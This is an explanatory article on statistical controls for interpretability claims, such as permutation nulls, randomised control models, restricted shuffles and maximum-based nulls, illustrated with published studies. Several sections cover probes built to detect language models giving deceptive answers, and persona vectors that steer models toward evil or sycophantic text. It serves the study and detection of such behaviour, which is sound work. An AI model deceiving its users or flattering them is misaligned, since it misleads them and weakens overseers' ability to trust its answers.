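# Controls that can falsify interpretability claims: permutation nulls, control models and frequency-matched baselines

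## What a control can refute in a claim about internal representations

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Many of its findings are claims about representation, such as that a pattern in those numbers stands for a part of speech, a geographic location or the truth of a sentence. Researchers infer representations from measurements, but a measurement can be correct even if the claim is false, because chance, the measuring method or an uninteresting property of the data can produce the same result. A control is an additional measurement for which the claim and a rival explanation predict different results.

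The claim "this direction represents deception" can be false even if all the figures reported in support of it are correct. Very similar claims have been published. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of language models to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. The classifiers did no better than guessing on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90 per cent on the reasoning versions of those models. By removing the directions they found and searching again, Boxo and colleagues counted 20 directions that "encode deception" in one model and nearly 100 in two others.

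### What the words refer to

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. It is like the noon readings from thermometers in every room of a house, written in a row. A *direction* is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. In the house, "kitchen minus the average of the other rooms" is a direction, and it gives the readings at any moment a score. For an activation h and a direction w, the score is the sum of the products, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

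A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. The usual probe is linear, meaning it consists of one direction and a cut-off, so people easily go from reporting a probe's accuracy to claiming that the model has a direction for that property. To train a probe on a house's thermometers, someone could note for a month when the oven was on, then fit the weights that best recover those notes from the thermometer readings. Fitting doesn't prevent the weights from picking up anything else that correlates with the oven being on, such as the hour of the day.

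A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained, without labels, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent* and is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. Researchers name the latents after training, based on the inputs that activate them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 latents for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. If latent i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, then an activation h is roughly Σ fᵢdᵢ, and the score of a probe with weights w splits into one contribution per latent: w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

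### Three rivals and their controls

A linear probe may separate honest from deceptive answers well by chance. An activation often holds thousands of numbers, and a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples, even a meaningless one. Scoring the probe on held-out examples helps, but searching several dozen layers for a good score produces a lucky result far more often than testing a single layer.

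The method could also be at fault. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still receives different words as different vectors, and those differences persist through its layers. Using its activations, a probe can separate sentences by their wording, so it will separate deceptive answers from honest ones if the two are worded differently.

The words in true and false answers could also differ in frequency. A true answer about the capital of France contains "Paris", while a false one may contain "Limoges", which is far rarer in text. Frequency itself affects a network's internal representations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that rare words occupy more identifiable but less diverse regions of the embedding space of BERT, an early language model, and that this distorts measures of similarity. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency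 in Language Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a model's linear representations of factual relations and the frequency of the relevant terms in its training text. This correlation doesn't necessarily count against a claim that the model represents a relation, since frequent exposure may be how it learns to do so. Frequency is a rival explanation only when the claim is about something else.

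A rival explanation becomes testable when we state it as a *null hypothesis*, which describes how the data would come out if the claimed effect were absent. The *test statistic* is the single number that expresses the finding, such as the probe's accuracy. The test compares the statistic's observed value with the values expected under the null hypothesis. Laboratory scientists also try a measure on *negative controls*, which lack the property, and *positive controls*, which are known to have it. A valid measure should detect the property only in the positive controls. For example, a pregnancy test that turns positive on tap water has failed its negative control. In interpretability, the controls are often whole models, such as an untrained network or a model that researchers have trained to lie.

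| Rival explanation | Control | What changes | What stays fixed | What counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Permutation null | Which label goes with which activation | The activations, the number of examples per label, every step of the analysis | Shuffled data often give a reading as high as the real one |
| The measure fires on any network | Control models | The network | The inputs, the labels, the analysis and, where possible, the architecture | A model without the property gives the same reading, or a model known to have it gives none |
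| Words differ in frequency | Frequency-matched baseline | The tokens or latents that serve as the comparison | How often they occur or fire, and the analysis | The gap between the finding and the comparison set closes |

Researchers can also use control models for a broader comparison, running the same measure on several models and checking whether the readings differ or stay equal, whichever the claim predicts. We call this comparison a "flatness check", which is not an established term.

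These controls work well together. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows probes for categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, through 32 stages of one small model's training. One control replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and spelling type. Another shuffles the labels among tokens matched in the same way, and a third gives a probe only these surface properties. A finding can also survive matching. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one group of SAE latents scored 1.59 percentage points below the others in accuracy and also fired at different rates. Pairing latents with similar firing rates left a gap of 2.07 points, so the difference in rates could not have been the explanation.

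The table omits a rival explanation that has caused a lot of trouble for deception probes, which is that the labels may correlate with some other concept. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, where 1 means that every deceptive example ranks above every honest one and 0.5 is guessing. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer anyway. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.999 on those examples, against 0.998 on the ones where the model had actually lied. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive, but it may equally have detected the instruction. A permutation null cannot distinguish between the two, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both, so a probe that detects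 only the instruction will still easily outperform the shuffled baseline.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went after this kind of rival by building data in which truth and the suspected concept point in opposite directions. In one test the prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets; the correct answer then appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B all the earlier probes but one ranked the obedient falsehoods above the disobedient truths, four of them with an AUROC below 0.1, and the exception ran backwards on other tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) puts the underlying difficulty exactly: if a probe's training contexts all call for truthful answers, the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide on every example, and those data support either reading of the probe. Only new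 data can separate them.

### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control in this literature is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels and tests each one for a response. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels searched were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. At the threshold used, p < 0.001, noise should make a given voxel significant less than once in a thousand tries, so about eight of the 8,064 would be expected to pass by chance, before any rule on cluster size. Once the analysis corrected for the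 number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at much looser thresholds. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported no such correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the dead salmon story to neural networks. The paper uses "dead salmon" narrowly, to mean an explanation produced by running a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its own example is a BERT with random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlate with whether the review is favourable, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance. The paper collects similar reports for other methods, including SAEs that yield apparently interpretable latents on random networks.

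Correcting for multiple tests removes the stray correlations, as it did for the fish, and the paper calls this the easy case. The harder case is an effect that is much larger than guessing would produce but no larger than the one the same method finds in a randomised network. The paper's main argument is therefore that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, computed from a limited sample by a procedure with its own errors, and that researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternative accounts of the computation. Comparing a result with guessing tests it against only one alternative, usually the least interesting one.

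The paper answers the objection that these faults belong to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them, by arguing that many of the proposed fixes are already statistical remedies, introduced case by case. Examples include limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines. The argument seems right, within limits. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and concedes that correcting dead salmons is a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can all beat a random network, and a null hypothesis of that sort can't distinguish between them.

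### Decodable, learned, used

Saying that a model "represents" a property can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often reported as evidence for another. The weakest claim is that some probe can decode the property from the activations. A stronger claim is that training produced this information or made it accessible. A third is that the model uses the information to produce its output. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) requires both information and use before a pattern of activations counts as representing a property. Harding also requires that the pattern can misrepresent, as when a model makes an error because it represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

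The permutation null and the frequency-matched baseline are the relevant controls for a claim that a property is decodable, but they don't measure how much of the activation the property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model in which a probe decodes phonetic information from the top layers with fair accuracy, although phonetic features contribute almost nothing to a reconstruction of those layers.

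Untrained control models can test whether training put the information in the representations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer of a trained BERT, with large effects. No layer did significantly better than in 100 copies of the network with random weights, though the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, the middle layers did significantly better than in the random copies.

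Showing that a model uses a representation requires changing the activation and observing the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested tiny models trained to close nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the direction it used did not lower accuracy. Blocking the one connection through which the model attends to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014.

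Interventions also need controls. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top hundreds shared only 12 latents. Deleting latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Deleting the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random sets flipped 1 per cent. The probe detected a real signal, but much of what it detected had little influence on the answer.

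### When a control fails

When a claim fails its control, it loses the support that the measurement seemed to give it, but the opposite claim gains none. Most of BERT's layers failed to beat the randomised networks on parts of speech, which undermined the claim that training had added to the part-of-speech information in those layers. It did not show that the layers lack this information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that much of it is already available in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, the older lie detectors failed even though the information they were meant to detect could be decoded from the model. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on examples in which obedience and truth conflict, and on the same Llama model it ranked every answer correctly in all three of their tests for confounding concepts.

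A probe's failure to recover a feature does not prove that the feature is absent either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects and finds middle-layer activations from which probes recover little about the count, although swapping those activations changes the model's answer. An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Deleting either node alone changes nothing because the other still carries the input, even though the output depends only on these two nodes.

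## How to build a permutation null

An analyst builds a permutation null by repeatedly shuffling the labels or pairings behind a claim and rerunning the analysis each time. The resulting distribution of the test statistic replaces a textbook figure for chance, such as 50 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question, and can differ widely from it. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, trained classifiers to recognise students with depressive symptoms from their smartphone records. The AUROC was 0.636, above the 0.5 that guessing gives on average, but the data covered only 38 students, seven of whom had the symptoms. Alve then shuffled the labels among the students 57 times and repeated the analysis. Nine of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels, and one reached 0.908. The method works the same way on activations.

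### The procedure

1. Fix the test statistic, and decide whether only high values count in the claim's favour.
2. Decide what to shuffle. The shuffle should break the link that the claim is about and leave the rest of the data alone. For a probe, this is the link between labels and activations. For a correlation across models, it is the link between each model's two scores.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on every shuffle, starting from the first step that uses the labels. If the real analysis fitted a probe at each layer and reported the best layer, each shuffle needs new probes and its own best layer.
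4. Compare the real value with the shuffled ones.

If b of the R shuffles match or beat the real value, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If 14 of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the real labelling, then p = (14 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.015. This means that a result at least this good would turn up about 15 times in 1,000 if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real labelling, which under the null hypothesis is no different from any other arrangement. Without this correction, a result that beat every shuffle would have p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. Alve cites Phipson and Smyth (2010), *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, for the correction.

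For the students, the formula gives p = (9 + 1)/(57 + 1) = 0.172. The number of shuffles also sets a minimum for p. With 199 shuffles, p can't go below 1/200 = 0.005, however strong the effect. Alve's other data set, wrist-motion recordings from 55 people, gave an AUROC of 0.928, which none of 201 shuffles reached, so p was at its minimum of 1/202, or about 0.005. Above the minimum, p is still an estimate. If 14 of 999 shuffles reach the real score, its standard error is about 0.004.

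### Which labels can trade places

The formula is valid only if the shuffled items are *exchangeable*, which means that under the null hypothesis, swapping their labels would not change the joint distribution of the data. Random assignment guarantees this. If a researcher tosses a fair coin to decide which prompts tell a model to lie, every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, so each shuffle is an assignment that could just as easily have occurred. In most interpretability data, nobody assigned the labels at random, so the analyst has to argue that the items are exchangeable.

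Tokens from the same text are usually not independent. Suppose a probe is trained on the tokens of 50 honest and 50 deceptive answers, each 200 tokens long. That makes 20,000 labelled activations but only 100 separate answers, and the tokens of each answer share a topic, a style and a label. If the analyst shuffles the labels token by token, every answer becomes roughly half honest and half deceptive. The probe then can't use topics that happen to be more common among the deceptive answers, as it can in the real data. The shuffled scores therefore cluster too tightly around 50 per cent, and a chance difference in topics can make the real score look significant. The correct method shuffles labels between whole answers, so that all the tokens of an answer get the same new label.

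Alve simulated studies with no real effect to measure how often this mistake produces false positives. Each simulated person contributed between 8 and 30 recordings that resembled one another. A test at the 5 per cent level that treated the recordings as independent gave a false positive in 70 to 80 per cent of the studies, and increasing the number of people from 20 to 80 did not lower that rate. When Alve shuffled labels between people, keeping each person's recordings together, the rates were between 2.5 and 10 per cent. Each of these lower rates comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, too few to distinguish it from the intended 5 per cent.

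Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, raise a similar problem. The heads in one layer all receive the same input, and layers differ in many ways, so two properties that both vary with depth will be correlated across heads even if they have no other connection. Similarly, models from one family share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training data. Swapping scores between families assumes that these shared features make no difference to the scores.

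In *restricted permutation*, the analyst shuffles labels only among items that are plausibly exchangeable, such as heads in the same layer or models in the same family. Every shuffle then preserves differences between layers or families, so those differences can't count as evidence for the claim. If all the items in a group share a label, as the tokens of a single answer do, the analyst has to shuffle labels between whole groups instead.

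### Twenty-one models from five families

A multilingual language model may process "dog" and "perro" with similar activations, and researchers have proposed several measures of how much a model shares between languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four of these measures on 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. If a measure captures sharing that matters, models that score high on it should also be good at applying a skill learned in one language to another. They trained each model on five tasks in English, tested it in up to nine other languages, and averaged the results into a transfer score. They then compared how each measure and the transfer score ranked the models, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

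Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how far the five nearest neighbours of each token's activation include other languages. The measure λ is the share of tokens that fit a statistical model of some other language better than a model of their own. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern in another.

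Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times across all the models and another 10,000 times within families only.

| Measure | ρ with transfer | p, free shuffling | p, shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.901 | .0001 | .014 |
| ANC | 0.839 | .0001 | .405 |
| λ | 0.525 | .018 | .056 |
| CKA | 0.136 | .558 | .931 |

A free shuffle may give an OPT model, trained mostly on English, the transfer score of a Qwen3 model trained on 119 languages and dialects. ANC's p-value of .0001 is the lowest possible with 10,000 such shuffles. It lets us reject the hypothesis that ANC and transfer are unrelated across these models, but differences between families are enough to make that hypothesis false, because OPT models score low on both and Qwen3 models score high on both.

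Shuffling within families keeps OPT low and Qwen3 high. About 40 per cent of these shuffles produced a correlation at least as high as ANC's 0.839, so the ranking of the families is enough to explain ANC's result. That result therefore does not support the claim that, of two models from the same family, the one with the higher ANC will transfer better.

Within-family shuffles reproduced ILO's correlation of 0.901 less often, with only 1.4 per cent matching it. This refutes the hypothesis that family differences fully explain ILO's relation to transfer. Model size could still explain it, since the models in a family differ mainly in size and larger ones tend to be better at everything. Holmström and colleagues controlled for size in a separate analysis, and ILO's correlation fell only to 0.845. But the size control doesn't protect against family differences, since ANC passed it too, at 0.836.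 No test combined the two controls.

The result of p = .405 also doesn't show that ANC is uninformative inside families. Four of the families have five models each, and the fifth, SmolLM3, has one. ANC's correlations with transfer were 0.90 in BLOOM, 1.00 in OPT, 0.70 in Qwen3 and −0.70 in XGLM. ILO's were 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.10, so the two measures differ mainly in Qwen3 and XGLM, which have ten models between them. With five models, the null distribution is small enough to work out by hand. Of the 120 possible orders, one gives ρ = 1 and four give 0.9, so BLOOM's 0.90 has a p-value of 5/120, or .042. (A full count already includes the real order, so it needs no correction.) Holmström and colleagues conclude that ANC's association rests on contrasts between families, but a more cautious reading is that these data can't establish anything beyond those contrasts.

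The p-value can also depend on the choice of statistic. For λ, taking the value at each model's peak layer gave a within-family p of .056, while averaging over layers gave .96. ILO stayed significant under both rules, at .014 and .009. The direction of the test should also be clear in advance. Holmström and colleagues describe theirs as one-tailed, counting only shuffles at or above the real value. But CKA's correlation is positive and the free shuffles centre on zero, so its one-tailed p should be below about .5. The reported .558 looks two-tailed. This does not affect the comparison of ANC and ILO.

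The claim being tested depends on which scores are shuffled together. Holmström and colleagues also kept each model separate and shuffled transfer scores among its nine non-English languages. ANC now passed with p < .001. Within a model, the median correlation between transfer and ANC's similarity between English and the target language was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for ILO. ANC may therefore predict which languages will benefit in a given model even if it can't rank the models of a family. The p-value is probably too low, because the same nine languages recur in all 21 models but the test treats each model's languages as a new sample.

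### Retrieval heads and their layers

A few attention heads, called retrieval heads, fetch specific facts from far back in a text. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested whether their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, differ in size from those of other heads. Earlier work had used this size to indicate how useful a head's dimensions are. In LLaMA-2-7B, 42 of the 1,024 heads qualified as retrieval heads, and their query weights were on average 0.47 standard deviations larger. An ordinary t-test, which treats all 1,024 heads as independent, gave p = 0.000007.

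Bayram then shuffled the "retrieval head" labels within each layer, 10,000 times, so that every layer kept its real number of retrieval heads. The p-value rose to .43. LLaMA-2's retrieval heads evidently sit in layers where the other heads also have large weights, and the test refutes the claim that they stand out from their neighbours. In OLMo-2-7B the difference was almost the same size, 0.50 standard deviations, but it remained significant (p = .0001), so the two cases could not be distinguished by effect size alone. The difference in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.49, was also significant (p = .0003). Because the two significant effects have opposite signs, they count against any general rule that retrieval heads use more, or less, of this capacity.

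Bayram's result for a fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, shows how a restricted permutation test can mislead. The difference was only 0.07 standard deviations and the p-value was .9998, which Bayram counts as no effect. But a p-value so close to 1 means that almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels did. Because each shuffle preserves the differences between layers, the null distribution need not centre on zero, and here it seems to lie well above it. LLaMA-3.1's retrieval heads probably have *smaller* weights than other heads in the same layer. A correlation of −0.15 that Bayram computed after removing layer averages also suggests this. A two-tailed test under restricted permutation should measure distance from the centre of the shuffled values, not from zero.

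### Label shuffles, random directions and control tasks

When a finding concerns a direction in activation space, many researchers replace the direction with a random one of the same length. This control takes less compute than a permutation null because it requires no refitting. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran both controls on the same result, so the two can be compared.

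Lu studied directions that appear to encode whether a language model's answer is correct, and suspected that they follow the model's own judgement of the answer. The informative cases are those where correctness and self-judgement conflict, which happens when the model rejects its own correct answer or endorses its own wrong one. In each of four models, Lu fitted one direction for correctness and one for self-judgement on maths problems and tested both on questions about films, then swapped the two datasets. The test statistic was the self-judgement direction's AUROC for ranking answers by self-judgement, minus the correctness direction's AUROC for ranking them by correctness. It ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 over the eight transfers.

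For each transfer, Lu refitted the directions 100 times on shuffled labels and also drew 100 pairs of random directions. None of these reached the real value, so all 16 p-values equal 1/101, or about .010. In seven of the eight transfers, however, the range containing 95 per cent of the label-shuffled values was 1.4 to 2.1 times as wide as the range for random directions. A likely reason is that a direction fitted to shuffled labels is still a difference between averages of real activations, so it tends to point where activations vary most, while a random direction mostly misses those dimensions. A random direction is therefore easier to beat, so although it is a fair control for the claim that any direction would do, it is a weak one for the claim that the labels matter.

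Hewitt and Liang introduced an older alternative, the *control task*, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be in class 17 in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these classes, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, if a large probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the control task, its selectivity is 5 points. If a simple probe scores 95 and 70 per cent, its selectivity is 25 points, and its result is better evidence about the activations even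 though its accuracy is lower.

Shuffling labels token by token would not reveal the large probe's problem. The shuffle destroys the regularity that a word usually has the same label, so the probes have nothing to memorise and both drop to chance accuracy on held-out text. The control task preserves that regularity. However, selectivity is a difference between two scores and has no p-value. To get one, the analyst would have to draw many random assignments of labels to words and use the resulting scores as a null distribution.

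All of these controls share the limit that applied to the deception probes confounded with instructions. Lu also fitted a direction using correctness labels alone. In all eight transfers, this direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu found this by testing on cases where correctness and the model's endorsement conflicted, and shuffling the correctness labels would not have exposed it.

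### Persona vectors in OLMo-3

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that usable *persona vectors*, which are directions associated with character traits, appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The finding held up well against both shuffled labels and random directions. To build a vector, they prompted the model OLMo-3-7B to continue stories about a character who was, for example, either malicious or kind, and subtracted the average activation for the kind stories from the average for the malicious ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the text more malicious. They built and tested vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at saved stages of the model's training, and had another language model score how strongly each text expressed the trait,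 from 0 to 100.

Such a result needs a control because any large enough push on a model's activations will change its output. For a persona vector v, the intervention replaces the activation h with

h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c sets the strength. Dividing by the length of v means that every vector pushes equally hard. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the real vectors with random directions and with vectors built from the same stories after flipping each story's label with probability one half. They used the same layer and strength throughout, at five stages of training.

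Wherever a real vector existed, its effect was 3 to 10 times as large as the effects of the controls, which mostly stayed near zero. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten comparisons, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. This shows that not just any push of the same size, or any split of the same stories, would have produced the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects. They used three random seeds per control, and three shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/4. They also flipped the labels after using them to discard stories that failed to show the intended trait, so the shuffles did not repeat that filtering. The gap is so wide and consistent across four traits that neither problem makes chance a plausible explanation, but either could have changed the conclusion if the effect had been only slightly larger than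 its controls.

### Common errors

Shuffling the labels only after fitting can make pure noise look significant. A probe with 4,096 weights, trained and scored on the same 200 examples, usually scores 100 per cent whatever the labels. If the analyst then shuffles the labels but keeps the fitted probe, accuracy drops to about 50 per cent on every shuffle and p takes its minimum value. If the analyst refits the probe each time, every shuffle also scores 100 per cent, so b = R and p = 1. Scoring on held-out examples removes this extreme case, but a milder form of the problem remains if the analyst repeats the fitting but not a choice made before it. In Alve's simulations with no real effect, an analyst picked the best of eight classifiers. Refitting only the winner on each shuffle gave false positives in 24 per cent of studies, compared with 4 per cent when the analyst also repeated the choice.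 Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

Cross-validation can let the true labels back into the null. It splits the data into folds and tests the classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Many programs use the labels to give each fold the same share of positive examples. Alve at first kept the folds built from the true labels while shuffling the labels everywhere else, and the average AUROC of the shuffles was 0.471 instead of 0.5. The shuffled labels are no longer balanced across these folds, and a fold that happens to receive many positives leaves few for training, so the classifier probably scores that fold too low. A null distribution centred too low makes the real result look stronger than it is. Rebuilding the folds for every shuffle brought the average to between 0.49 and 0.50. Alve noticed the error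 only by checking where the null was centred, which is easy to do when the expected value is known.

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. In Lu's study, the weakest effect (0.138) and the strongest (0.761) have the same p-value because both reach the minimum possible with 100 shuffles. This limit matters more when a study reports several tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of Lu's 16 comparisons would need p ≤ .05/16, or about .003. Reaching that threshold takes at least 319 shuffles, so no result could pass with 100. Alve regards 999 shuffles as standard for a headline result but acknowledges using fewer, because each shuffle requires rerunning the entire analysis.

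## When the finding is the best of many candidates

Interpretability researchers often score every latent in a dictionary and report the best one; they rarely test a single latent chosen in advance. A permutation null for the reported latent alone gives the wrong p-value, because it describes how well a latent chosen in advance would score by chance, while the reported latent was selected as the best of perhaps 20,000.

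### How well the best of 20,000 scores by chance

Suppose that no latent in the dictionary has any connection with deception. A test at the 5 per cent level still lets through about 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 of them. Reporting only the top scorer doesn't help. If the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the best of 20,000 averages about z = 4. A latent chosen in advance reaches 3.8 about once in 14,000 tries, which looks like overwhelming evidence. For the best of 20,000, however,

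P(best ≥ 3.8) = 1 − (1 − 0.000072)^20,000 ≈ 0.76

so about three in four searches through pure noise match or beat that score. The best latent has to reach about 4.56 before chance would produce such a winner in only 5 per cent of searches.

### The null of the maximum

The *null of the maximum* compares the winner of the real search with the winners of searches through shuffled data.

1. Shuffle the labels among exchangeable items, and use the same shuffled labels for every latent, layer and position.
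2. Repeat the full search, over everything the real analysis searched.
3. Keep only the best score.
4. Do this many times, say 999, and count how many of the winners match or beat the real one. The usual formula turns the count into a p-value.

Brain-imaging researchers have long used this method, and *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains why it works. A search produces at least one false positive exactly when its best score passes the threshold, so a threshold that only 5 per cent of null winners pass limits the risk of any false positive to 5 per cent. Shuffling whole images also preserves the correlations between their parts, which is why step 1 uses one shuffle for all latents.

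The same threshold applies to the runners-up if each latent's score depends only on that latent. The weights of a classifier fitted to all the latents together don't meet this condition. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a paper on interpreting models of nucleotide sequences, points out that shuffled labels calibrate such weights only if no candidate has a real effect.

Scores also need a common scale. Otherwise, a latent whose score varies widely under shuffling will have the best score in most shuffles and set the threshold for all the others. *SeqMaestro* avoids this by converting each candidate's score to a p-value against its own shuffled scores, then recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

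### Bonferroni correction and false discovery rate

*Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, as was needed for Lu's 16. Like the null of the maximum, it limits the probability of even one false positive, and it does so however the candidates are related. For 20,000 independent latents, the two methods give matching thresholds, since .05/20,000 = .0000025 corresponds to z = 4.56. But a permutation test needs at least 399,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, while the null of the maximum works with 999.

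Bonferroni is too strict when candidates are correlated. Suppose that the 20,000 latents are 2,000 sets of ten identical copies. The search then contains only 2,000 separate tests, and a best score of 4.05 is enough for significance. Bonferroni would still require 4.56, so a latent that scored 4.3 would fail. The null of the maximum adjusts automatically, because the copies' scores rise and fall together in every shuffle. Real dictionaries are less extreme, but their latents often overlap, and neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain assumptions, as the number of tests grows, this kind of permutation threshold becomes practically as good as the one an analyst would choose if they knew the true dependence.

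A researcher who wants a list of latents for further study may accept a few false positives. *False discovery rate* (FDR) control limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. *SeqMaestro* estimates this share by dividing the average number of candidates that pass with shuffled labels by the number that pass with the real labels. If 1,400 latents pass the 5 per cent threshold with the real labels and an average of 1,000 pass with shuffled labels, about 71 per cent of the list is probably false. If 150 latents pass a stricter threshold with the real labels and an average of 15 pass with shuffled labels, the estimate falls to 10 per cent.

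Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied FDR control to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, to find those related to the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff" for each latent, an artificial variable that imitates its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the labels, and then gave a classifier the latents and knockoffs together. The classifier should rely more on an irrelevant latent than on its knockoff about as often as the reverse, so the number of knockoffs that lead by a given margin estimates the number of irrelevant latents that do. At a target FDR of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 latents.

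The guarantee limits the average share of false positives to 10 per cent over many repetitions of the study. The share in any one study can be higher, so researchers can't report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 latents are false positives, although Enkhbayar suggests they can. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent's failure to qualify doesn't establish that it is either. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs follow the latents' real distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, although the third-ranked latent is inactive on about 95 per cent of inputs.

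### A search through 32,000 latents

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applies the null of the maximum to an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. This model keeps using a few words, including "consciousness" and "reality", when asked open questions such as "what fascinates you?". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected about 4,000 answers, half to introspective questions and half to practical requests, such as for a soup recipe. They searched some 32,000 latents for ones more active in the 1,633 introspective answers containing the typical words (group A) than in 1,994 practical answers (group C).

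The test statistic was the largest difference in mean activation between the groups,

max over i of (ā_A,i − ā_C,i)

where i runs over the latents. Its real value was 31.55. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then reassigned the answers to groups at random 200 times, keeping the group sizes, and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 3.34. None reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about .005.

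The size of the dictionary can't explain a difference 22 times the average null maximum. But the test rejects only the hypothesis that answers are interchangeable between the groups, which was never plausible. One group contains answers with philosophical vocabulary and the other contains recipes and repair instructions, so some latent was almost certain to respond to the difference in subject.

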